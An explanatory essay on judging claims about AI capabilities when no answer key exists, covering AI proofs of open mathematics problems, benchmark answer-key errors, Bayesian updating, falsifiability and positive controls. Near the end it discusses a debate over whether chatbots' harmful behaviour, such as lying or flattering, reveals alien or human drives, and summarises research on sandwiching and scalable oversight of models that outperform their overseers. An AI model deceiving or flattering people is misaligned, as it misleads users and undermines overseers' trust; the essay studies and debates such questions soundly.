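# How to evaluate claims about AI capabilities when there is no ground truth to check them against

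## What it means to have no ground truth

Evaluators usually test an artificial intelligence (AI) system by writing questions, recording the answers, and counting how many of the system's answers match. Most of the systems at issue today are language models, programs that learn to predict what comes next from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code or draft proofs. The *ground truth* of a question is its correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. It can differ from the *answer key*, the list of recorded answers that the grader uses, because the key can be wrong. People increasingly want to know whether a model can do things for which no answer key exists, and evaluators can't test that by counting matches.

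In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists build their account of the universe on this theory, and whether it has a firm mathematical footing is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the proof runs to 1,147 pages, and OpenAI kept it private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Outsiders could not check the claim, because they had no accepted solution to compare the proof with, few people could have worked through a proof that long, and nobody outside had the text.

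### Five ways for an answer to be missing

Sometimes ground truth is missing because the event has not happened yet. Suppose a model puts a 70% chance on a certain bill becoming law by the end of next year. An evaluator can't check that forecast until the bill becomes law or the year ends. Even then, one outcome does little to test it, because a good forecaster expects bills given a 70% chance to fail three times in ten. The evaluator needs many forecasts, all recorded before the outcomes are known.

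Other questions can be answered now, but answering them is expensive. A model might propose a drug to slow kidney disease. Finding out whether it works requires giving the drug to some patients and not to others, then following both groups, perhaps for years. Few evaluators will pay for a trial each time a model makes a suggestion. They use a cheaper measurement instead, such as how tightly the molecule binds to a protein in a dish, and the evaluation then depends on how well that measurement predicts the drug's effect in patients.

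An answer can also be beyond people's ability to check. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to another Millennium problem, on the equations that describe how fluids flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a 166-page write-up and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the write-up was technically correct but found it very hard to read.

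Some claims have no ground truth because their central word has no agreed meaning. Two people can agree about every line of a transcript and still disagree about whether the model *understands* the proof it wrote, because one means "can use the idea on a new problem" and the other means something about inner experience. More data will not settle their disagreement. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) treats words of this kind as hypothetical constructs, which are explanatory factors that nobody observes directly. Gravity and intelligence are constructs too, but a construct is useful only if people share an understanding of what it means and the test measures what it claims to measure. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test designed for humans. The dog scores zero, at least partly because it cannot read, so the score tells us little about its intelligence. The usual solution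 for "understands" is to substitute a claim that could turn out false, such as "solves new variants of this problem at least half the time", though this leaves the question about inner experience unanswered.

Finally, someone may have the evidence and not share it. The Yang–Mills proof is a clear case, and a less obvious one is OpenAI's release, on October 6, 2026, of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, published the results it judged significant enough, and released neither the prompts nor the model's name. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the failures published too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos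 matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A specialist can check any one proof from the manuscripts, but evaluating a claim about what the model can do also requires knowing the problems on which it made no progress. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't a success rate, since OpenAI may have left out solutions it found too minor to publish.

A remedy for one of these obstacles doesn't work for another, so it helps to identify which ones apply to a claim. For example, publishing a model's reasoning doesn't show whether its forecast will come true, and waiting doesn't settle whether a model "understands" something. The Yang–Mills claim faces at least two obstacles, because even if OpenAI released the text, its length would still make it hard to check.

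### When the answer key is wrong

An evaluator with a wrong answer key can be worse off than one with no key, if nobody suspects the key is wrong. A recent example is FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. FrontierMath consists of several hundred original and extremely hard mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians wrote them and other experts reviewed them. After second reviews of a random subsample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 problem in 20 had an error that needed correcting, and noted that other major benchmarks had similar error rates.

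That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version appeared on June 12. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, with 338 left in the set. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) had errors, about eight times the earlier estimate.

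Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes these as "small but critical errors" and reports that all models scored higher on the new version but ranked in much the same order. A wrong answer in the key takes points from every model that solves the problem correctly, so it lowers all the scores without changing the order much. It also limits the best possible score. If each of the 147 errors had made the recorded answer wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 58% on the original set. Some errors may not have done so, in which case the limit was higher. Anyone who cited the unsolved problems before June 2026 as proof of what models could not do was relying partly on Epoch's mistakes, so claims of inability also need a sound answer key.

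### A score is not yet a capability

Even a perfect answer key yields only a score on a particular test. Burden calls this performance and separates it from capability, the underlying property of the system that produces good or bad results across tests. Most people want to know about capability. A model that solves 80% of a set of mazes is probably better than one that solves 50% of them, but if the mazes were trivial, neither model is any good, and you can't tell that from the scores. A statement such as "reliably solves mazes up to 30 squares wide" would still apply on a different test, because it ties success to difficulty. The evaluator can't read such a statement directly off a score and has to infer it from many performances, with some understanding of what makes a maze hard. Burden also asks what we should say about a chess program that beats the world champion and loses to an amateur,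 since even a brilliant performance doesn't rule out that kind of weakness.

A *capability claim* is a statement that a given system can, or cannot, do a given kind of task under stated conditions. Many of these conditions are set by the *harness*, the software around the model that manages its prompts, memory and tools during a test. Epoch's harness for FrontierMath lets the model write and run Python code, with at most 30 seconds for each run. The model has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. At 660,000 tokens it must submit an answer in its next message, and if it exceeds the full budget the session ends. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or no answer earns zero. A model can therefore score zero because the mathematics was beyond it, or because it ran out of tokens while on a promising route. A zero establishes that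 the model did not solve the problem with this budget and these tools, but not the stronger claim that it cannot solve the problem.

### Odds in place of a grade

When nobody can grade an answer, evidence can still make it more or less believable, and there is simple arithmetic for how much. It needs three quantities. The *prior odds* are how likely a claim is compared with its rival before the new evidence comes in. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the rival is true. Multiplying the two gives the *posterior odds*, which are the odds after the evidence:

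posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have a proof in Lean. Sutherland expects most of the proofs in the manuscripts to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. For illustration, we can assume prior odds of 4 to 1 that a particular manuscript without a Lean proof of its main result is sound, which is a probability of 80%.

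A specialist now spends a week reading the proof and reports no serious error. Suppose she would report this 95% of the time if the proof is sound, and 50% of the time if it is flawed. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. Multiplying the prior odds of 4 to 1 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 7.6 to 1, so her review raises the probability that the proof is sound from 80% to about 88%.

If the manuscript were so dense that she would miss a flaw 90 times in 100, her report would read the same, but the likelihood ratio would drop to 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the probability would rise only from 80% to 81%. An expert's failure to find a flaw is very weak evidence until we know how often that expert detects flaws that exist.

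People will disagree about the prior. A sceptic who starts at odds of 1 to 4 ends up at about 32% after the specialist's first report, rather than 88%. Both sides can still agree that the report multiplied the odds by 1.9, and an evaluation can hope to establish that factor. But measuring the 50% rate at which readers miss flaws requires giving them proofs whose flaws are already known. The calculation therefore relies on ground truth about other proofs, even though there is none for this manuscript.

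### Two worlds with the same outputs

To see why the borrowing was unavoidable, suppose a model has answered 100 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers nobody knows. An evaluator wants to estimate the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. The correct answer to a question is its *label*, and a *label-free method* judges answers without using any labels.

1. Imagine a world A in which the correct answer to every question is the one the model gave. Its accuracy is 100%.
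2. Imagine a world B in which the correct answer to every question is the opposite one. Its accuracy is 0%.
3. The evaluator has exactly the same material in both worlds: the same questions and answers, the same explanations and stated confidence, the same replies when the questions are put again.
4. A method that starts from the same material arrives at the same estimate. Call it v, a number between 0 and 1.
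5. In world A the estimate is off by 1 − v. In world B it is off by v. These two errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

No method can do better across both worlds than answering "50%" every time, which takes no evaluation. Randomness doesn't help, because a randomized method has the same spread of estimates in both worlds, so its average errors still add up to at least 1. More questions or more computing power don't help either, because the five steps don't depend on them.

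World B can look silly if one of the questions is whether 91 is prime, because 91 is 7 × 13 and no imagined world can change that. An evaluator who can factor 91 has a label, and a single label is enough to tell world A from world B. The two worlds represent possibilities that the evaluator cannot rule out, and any outside knowledge reduces those possibilities. Suppose past experience justifies the belief that the model's accuracy lies between 70% and 90%. An estimate of 80% then cannot miss by more than 10 percentage points. This guarantee depends entirely on the belief and no longer holds if the belief is false.

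Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, applies the argument to calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Wang compares two worlds in which the model's outputs are the same, but the gap is zero in one and large and constant in the other. An estimate made without labels would be the same in both worlds, so it must be off by at least half the gap in one of them. Wang puts the worst-case error of such an estimate at one half, under a condition on how quickly the gap can change with confidence. A corollary extends the limit to the common practice of having one language model judge another. If the judge has only the questions and the answers, the limit applies however capable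 the judge is.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and its figure of one half needs some care. As printed, accuracy in Wang's second world exceeds confidence by 100 percentage points, which would require accuracy above 100% for any model with nonzero confidence. Possible numbers give a result nearly as strong. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. In one world, 90% of its answers are correct and its calibration error is 0. In the other, all its answers are wrong and the error is 0.9. Any label-free estimate of the error will be off by at least 0.45 in one of these worlds.

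This result does not make label-free evaluation worthless. As Wang acknowledges, the theorem concerns the worst case when the evaluator assumes nothing, and the paper's measurements show that an ordinary case can be quite different. On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the rank correlations between three models' confidence and their accuracy were between 0.55 and 0.95. The models' confidence therefore carried information about which answers were correct, though Wang could establish this only because MMLU has labels.

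The paper also reports that confidence mostly failed to predict the size of the calibration error, and offers this as support for the theorem. That evidence is too weak to rely on. Several of the tests gave a correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, the values that three data points produce, and three points are unlikely to reveal a relation even if there is one.

The corollary about judges should be read the same way. It compares two worlds in which the correct answers are reversed but the judge's opinions are the same. A cardiologist who grades a model's answers about heart disease is usually in a different position, because she learned from real patients and would have learned something different if the facts had been different. Anyone who relies on her is assuming this. If she is right on at least 95% of the yes-or-no questions at hand, the share of the model's answers that she agrees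 with is within 5 percentage points of the model's true accuracy, a far better guarantee than one half. A language model that knows some cardiology can serve as a judge in the same way. The theorem allows this, but it implies that the 95% figure must come from something other than the judge's own claims.

Every label-free method rests on an assumption that connects what the evaluator can observe to what is correct, and the evaluator has to name and test that assumption. This is true even of methods that use Lean. When Epoch AI announced 68 open problems with no answer key, it could promise that Lean would check any proposed proof, but that check settles a problem only if the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. AI had translated 18 of the 68 statements, and Epoch warned that errors might remain. The Hindustan Times reports a related problem with the Navier–Stokes proof.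 A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper, although Hansen thinks the code does reflect a real solution.

Evaluators can test an assumption on cases with known answers, for example by giving the cardiologist old cases with confirmed diagnoses. Such a test cannot show whether the assumption also holds where the answers are unknown. Wang observes that a calibration monitor built on one body of data cannot detect miscalibration on another without labels from the new data. Similarly, an evaluator who tests a judge on exam questions and then uses it on unsolved problems is assuming that the judge is as reliable on those problems as it was on the exam questions.

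## Turning a claim into rival hypotheses that can fail

Evaluators can test a claim only if it is specific enough to turn out false. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president of science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which had been "open for decades".

The word "open" came from erdosproblems.com, where Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues Erdős's problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reports Bloom's reply that he marks a problem as open when he hasn't seen a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Days earlier, Sébastien Bubeck, also of OpenAI, had described one of these results accurately, praising the model's literature search for finding that problem 339 had been solved 20 years before. Weil deleted his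 post, and according to The Decoder the researchers admitted the mistake. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, the mathematicians who ran the searches, list the ten under "previously published solutions" in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). At the end of that month, Bloom's site still marked 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

Finding a forgotten paper is a useful capability, and someone could have made a good claim about it. But Weil's wording fit two hypotheses, that GPT-5 had written ten new proofs and that it had found ten old ones. We'd expect ten correct solutions under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and we can't tell from the solutions alone which is true.

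### Specifying the claim

Before testing a claim, an evaluator should specify the system, the task, the conditions, the comparison, the success rate the claim requires, and the amount of human help. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) specifies most of these for Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 open problems. Its set-up contrasts usefully with Weil's post.

| To specify | Weil's post | FrontierMath Erdős |
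|---|---|---|
| System | "GPT-5" | Five named models, all in the same published harness |
| Task | "Found solutions" to "previously unsolved" problems | Prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 |
| Conditions | None given | One attempt per problem, at most $300 and 72 hours, no internet, an offline library of 476,000 papers |
| Comparison | "Open for decades", which suggests that people had tried and failed | The five models with one another |
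| Success rate | Ten successes in an unknown number of attempts | The share of all 68 that a model resolves |
| Human help | Not mentioned | None during an attempt |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four models resolved none. Suppose someone had claimed in advance that Astra could resolve at least 10% of them. If its true rate were 10% and the problems were independent, it would resolve two or fewer only about 3% of the time, so the result counts heavily against the claim. The vaguer claim that "Astra can solve open Erdős problems" is still consistent with the result, because Astra resolved two.

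A required rate also makes the word "can" more precise. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". People will disagree about what counts as reliable unless someone specifies a rate.

The task and the comparison also need to be defined carefully. When GPT-5.2 Pro produced its argument for Erdős problem 728, the website's statement of the problem was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). A vague statement lets a solver pick the easiest reading. As for the comparison, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has warned that many of the easier Erdős problems have never had serious study, according to The Decoder. A problem may therefore have stayed open for 50 years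 because nobody tried to solve it.

### Claims that nothing could count against

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He relied on the fact that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it.

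In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper contrasts Albert Einstein's theory of gravity with the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory that behaviour stems from feelings of inferiority. Einstein's theory implied that starlight bends by a definite amount near the sun, and the astronomers who measured it during the 1919 eclipse could have found otherwise. Adler's theory could explain opposite actions. A man who pushes a child into the water needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who jumps in to save the child needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Adler's followers saw confirmation everywhere, which Popper thought was the theory's weakness, since no behaviour could have counted against it.

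Some claims about AI are also untestable because nobody has defined their main term. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes AGI as AI that can learn and reason like humans, which can be read in several ways. If it means learning unfamiliar puzzle games as efficiently as people do, there is decent evidence that Astra qualifies. It needed about half as many actions as people on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of such games, though its score depended heavily on the harness. If AGI means doing the work of most professions at least as well as the professionals, puzzle games are weak evidence, and Astra ranked lower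 than its predecessor had on a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. The foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. A critic who says Astra isn't AGI without defining the term is making an equally untestable claim.

Sceptics, too, can protect their view from disproof, by saying that any AI proof merely recombined known ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom admit that this is hard to judge, since even a famous problem may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed. Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a measure of AI progress, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and could be solved with familiar techniques. He then made his scepticism testable by selecting, in advance, problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and would very probably contain important new ideas.

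*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the same accusation against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues say the pair treat harmful behaviour by chatbots as evidence of alien drives but discount friendly behaviour as something training would produce anyway. If a theory makes friendly and harmful behaviour about equally likely, neither supports it, so the complaint has force. But the essay's own alternative, that misbehaving models show "human drives", has the same problem. Humans flatter, lie, confess and sacrifice themselves, so it is hard to see what a chatbot could do that would count against that explanation.

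One commenter replied that the dangerous behaviour may appear only in much more capable systems, and that people dismiss laboratory demonstrations as artificial. This may be true, and a theory isn't false just because we can't test it yet. But its defenders can't then cite today's models as strong support, and critics who reject every demonstration should describe one they would accept.

### Blaming something else

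Even a precise claim can survive a failed test. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself. Physicists derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with *auxiliary assumptions*, such as assumptions about their instruments. If the prediction fails, they can infer only that something in the group is wrong. W. V. O. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that we can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, if we change enough of our other beliefs. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis.

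The zeros in FrontierMath Erdős, for example, count against the four models' mathematical ability only if a model that found a proof could also have written it in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, partly because Lean's library lacks some standard results. They think the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability. This is reasonable, but someone could use the same explanation to defend a claim of ability against any score of zero.

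Logic alone doesn't settle the matter, so Popper answered with a rule of conduct. We may add an auxiliary assumption to save a theory only if it leads to new tests. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers blamed an unseen planet instead of Newton's theory, calculated where the planet should be, and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet when Mercury strayed, but nobody found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit without one.

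So anyone who blames Lean should make a prediction, such as that the transcripts of failed attempts contain correct proofs in ordinary mathematical language. If specialists read the transcripts and find no such proofs, the explanation has failed that test.

### Listing the rivals

In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt argued that some sciences advance faster than others because their researchers habitually work with several hypotheses at once. They write down the alternatives, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one, and run it cleanly. Then they divide the remaining hypotheses into finer ones and start again.

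For a claim that a model solved a hard problem by itself, the usual rivals are these.

| Rival hypothesis | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model memorised the answer | The solution matches text from before the end of training, and the model does much worse on new variants |
| The model found the answer in the literature | The log shows it opening the source, and it fails without search |
| A person steered it | The key idea appears first in a user's message, and the model fails when a stranger supplies only the problem |
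| Someone picked one success from many attempts | Fresh runs on the same problem mostly fail |
| The graders were lenient | Graders who don't know who wrote the answer reject it |

Evaluators should write down the predictions before they look at the results, because it's too easy to adjust them afterwards. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who noticed that GPT-5.2 made little headway on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to present the problem as easier than it was. This counts as human steering if "steering" means any prompting that an ordinary user wouldn't think of, but not if it means supplying mathematical ideas. Anyone who chooses between these definitions after seeing the proof will tend to choose the one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

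A rival hypothesis can be more plausible for one result than for another with the same score. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), DeepMind had official certification, while former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. Lenient grading was therefore a more serious rival explanation for OpenAI's score.

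FrontierMath Erdős addresses several rival hypotheses by giving the models no internet access or guidance and by reporting every problem, so the researchers can't leave out failures. However, no design excludes a rival that nobody thought of. Duhem argued against "crucial experiments" that refuting all the other hypotheses on a list proves the last one only if the list is complete, and a physicist never knows that it is. It is therefore sensible to reserve some probability for an explanation that isn't on the list.

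### Three hypotheses about one proof

Suppose a model produces a proof of a problem that a website marks as open. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the proof is either correct and new, correct but a rediscovery of a published proof, or flawed. A specialist librarian searches the literature and finds no earlier proof. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of an empty search | Product | Probability after |
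|---|---|---|---|---|
| New proof | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.33 |
| Old proof rediscovered | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.17 |
| Flawed proof | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.50 |

The products add up to 0.575, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The 0.20 means the librarian would miss an existing proof one time in five. The two 0.95s allow for a small chance that she reports a match by mistake.

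The empty search is strong evidence against rediscovery, whose probability drops from 0.50 to 0.17. It doesn't help separate a new proof from a flawed one, and the odds between them stay at 2 to 3. The probability that the proof is correct falls from 0.70 to 0.50, because one way it could have been correct was by copying a published proof.

Someone has to read the proof. In the earlier example, the specialist's clean report multiplied the odds of soundness by 1.9. If the same specialist finds no serious error in this proof, the probabilities become about 0.43 for a new proof, 0.23 for a rediscovery and 0.34 for a flawed proof.

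Recent cases support giving rediscovery so much weight. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted what he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution of an open Erdős problem, number 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported screening 700 conjectures that Bloom's site marked as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 13 as addressed, five by apparently new solutions and eight by solutions already in the literature, while Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions and nine existing ones. On either count, more than 60% of the 13 were rediscoveries. The invented numbers imply that 71% of correct proofs are rediscoveries. Bloom's list has received a lot of attention since then, so the right figure today may well be lower.

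For problem 728, a forum participant called KoishiChan searched for an earlier solution and found none. This result is worth taking seriously because KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, which suggests a low chance of missing a paper that exists. A second search by the same person in the same databases would add much less, since it would probably miss any paper the first one missed.

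### Severe testers and Bayesians

The calculation above is *Bayesian*, meaning that it assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them on evidence. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends a different standard in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). A claim passes a *severe test* if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. The librarian's search is a fairly severe test of "nobody has published this proof", because she would have found a published one 80% of the time. It is not a test of "the proof is sound", because that claim would have passed 95% of the time even if it were false.

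Both approaches reach the same verdict here, but they disagree about the starting probabilities. Severe testers ask where 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 came from. They object that this particular proof is either new or it isn't, and that a generous prior can make an untested claim look good. Bayesians reply that passing a good test isn't enough if true claims are rare. If 100 of 10,000 claimed proofs of famous conjectures are correct, and a referee passes 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, she passes 95 correct proofs and 495 wrong ones, so 84% of the proofs that pass are wrong. Mayo answers that this figure describes the group, not how thoroughly any one proof has been tested. That seems right, but a journal editor who has to accept or reject the proof also needs the 84% figure.

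Severe testers and Bayesians also disagree about whether an evaluator's plans matter. Suppose a model answers 12 yes-or-no questions with known answers and gets 9 right and 3 wrong. If the evaluator had planned to ask exactly 12 questions, a model that guesses would do at least this well 7.3% of the time. If she had planned to stop at the third wrong answer, it would do so 3.3% of the time. Severe testers therefore think the strength of the evidence against guessing depends on the plan. Bayesians disagree, because the likelihood ratio between any two accuracy rates is the same under both plans. Severe testers object that Bayesians are ignoring how easily a procedure can mislead us. Bayesians reply that a plan does matter when it determines which results are announced, because the evidence then includes the fact that they were announced.

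### Does the evidence match the claim?

Even after ruling out the rival hypotheses, an evaluator may have evidence only for a narrower claim than the headline claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) borrows the concept of *validity* from psychological testing, meaning how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score. The first step in its framework is to decide whether the claim is about a *criterion*, which someone can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook exercises, or about a construct such as "reasoning". Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) condenses the framework into three questions for policymakers: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Weil claimed that GPT-5 had produced new proofs, but its results showed only that it could return solutions to problems on a list.

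Salaudeen and colleagues work through GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Suppose a model scores well on it.

- For the claim that the model answers such multiple-choice questions accurately, the evaluator mainly has to check that the questions cover the subject (content validity) and that the result holds in other settings (external validity).
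- For the claim that it answers scientific questions in general, she also needs criterion validity, meaning evidence that GPQA scores predict results on other measures, such as real graduate exams. The authors found no test of whether GPQA accuracy predicts later performance.
- For the claim that the model has general reasoning ability, she needs construct validity too. GPQA scores should go along with other tests of reasoning and should not simply reflect memorised facts. Neither has been established.

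Another kind of validity, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people act on the score, for example by replacing workers with a system that is only good at multiple-choice questions.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, object to an earlier step. Treating a score as evidence of capability already presupposes a theory of what capability is, and evaluators rarely say which theory they hold. Most simply report average accuracy, which amounts to assuming

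observed score = true score + random error,

where the errors average out to zero. Jo and Wilson think this is tolerable for people and wrong for language models, whose results shift systematically with the wording of a question, the model's settings and the preceding conversation. Asking more questions in the same style doesn't remove a shift that the style itself causes.

Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks, with several wordings of each question, and analysed the results under different theories. One model had the same accuracy on two of the tasks, but under a theory that accounts for question difficulty, its estimated ability was lower on the task with easier questions. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to publish a card that explains what a higher score means, what skills the task involves, which sources of variation the evaluators averaged over or held fixed, and whether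 the conclusion holds under another plausible theory.

Some researchers would skip the theory and ask only whether benchmark scores predict useful outcomes. Salaudeen and colleagues have some sympathy with this, because if olympiad scores reliably predict linear-algebra scores, people can use them to make that prediction without agreeing on what "mathematical reasoning" is. Jo and Wilson accept that real outcomes are the final test, but want explicit theories when people use scores to make scientific claims. An evaluator assessing a claim about unsolved problems often has no outcomes to check a prediction against, so she has to base her argument on a construct such as "research ability". Salaudeen and colleagues point out that AI evaluation still has no explicit account of how its constructs relate to one another and to anything measurable.

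## Testing in small steps, starting from cases with known answers

A single impressive demonstration rarely shows which rival hypothesis is true, because success and failure can each have several causes. An evaluator usually learns more from a series of small experiments, each designed to rule out one hypothesis. She should start with the experiments that best distinguish the hypotheses at the lowest cost.

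Suppose a company announces that its model proved an open conjecture, and a sceptic suspects that the company picked one lucky success from many attempts. Suppose also that the model would succeed 80% of the time if the company is right and 5% of the time if the sceptic is right. The evaluator runs it five more times. The chance of at least three successes is 94% if the company is right and about 0.1% if the sceptic is right, so three or more successes multiply the odds in the company's favour by about 800. FrontierMath Erdős caps each attempt at $300, and under that cap the five runs cost at most $1,500. A specialist's week of reading probably costs more, and in the earlier example her clean report multiplied the odds of soundness by only 1.9.

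The reruns can't show whether the model memorised the proof, because a model that memorised it would succeed again. To test for memorisation, the evaluator needs new variants of the problem, which take an expert time to write. She may not need them if the model fails the reruns.

### Starting where the answers are known

An evaluator should check that a method works on questions with known answers before using it on a question nobody can answer. One way is to plant a case with a known answer, called a *positive control*, and see whether the method detects it.

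Physicists ran an unusually demanding positive control in 2010. LIGO in the United States and Virgo in Italy are detectors for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space produced by colliding black holes and neutron stars. Nobody had yet observed these waves directly. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* describes how the analysts agreed beforehand to let a few colleagues secretly add fake signals to the data. On September 16 the detectors recorded what looked like two massive objects spiralling together. The scientists spent months on the event, wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. They learned that the signal was one of the fakes when they opened an envelope in March 2011.

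The analysts had found the planted signal, but they concluded that it came from two black holes in the direction of Canis Major. The injection team had meant to imitate a neutron star and a black hole elsewhere in the sky. The injection team had caused the mismatch by using old software with an outdated model of the signal and a wrong sign at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these bugs, they recovered the right values. Anyone who had assumed that the answer in the envelope was correct would have blamed a sound analysis.

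A test that flags everything also passes a positive control, so the analysts needed to know how often noise alone would look like a signal. LIGO and Virgo's *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) describes how they measured this. They shifted the detectors' data relative to one another by longer than a gravitational wave takes to travel between the sites. No real wave could then appear at two sites at once, so any remaining match was an accident. Shifting about half a year of data 100 times gives only about 50 years of accidental matches, so they ran more shifts for this event and found that noise would produce a match like it less than once in 7,000 years.

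The same checks work on people who read AI-written proofs. An evaluator can slip 20 proofs with known flaws into a specialist's pile, along with some that are known to be sound. If the specialist catches 10 of the 20, her miss rate is about 50%, the figure assumed earlier. But with only 20 flawed proofs, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, so a clean report from her multiplies the odds that a proof is sound by between 1.3 and 3.5. The planted flaws also have to resemble the real ones, because catching a reversed inequality in a textbook proof is little evidence that she would catch a subtle gap in a 166-page argument.

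Sometimes a model can answer questions about a subject better than anyone who is checking it. *Sandwiching*, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, imitates this situation with questions that experts can answer. The model is better at the task than the participants but worse than the experts. The participants try to get correct answers from the model without expert help, and the experts score the results at the end.

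Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. On MMLU exam questions, people working alone got 57% right, the model got 66% at its best, and people who could chat with the model got 75%. Experts would score an estimated 90%.

The human figures behind this seemingly encouraging result come from only four people. The researchers excluded a fifth, who beat the model without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible with an unsolved problem. They were overconfident too, as their combined vote was right 81% of the time when it reached the maximum confidence of 99%.

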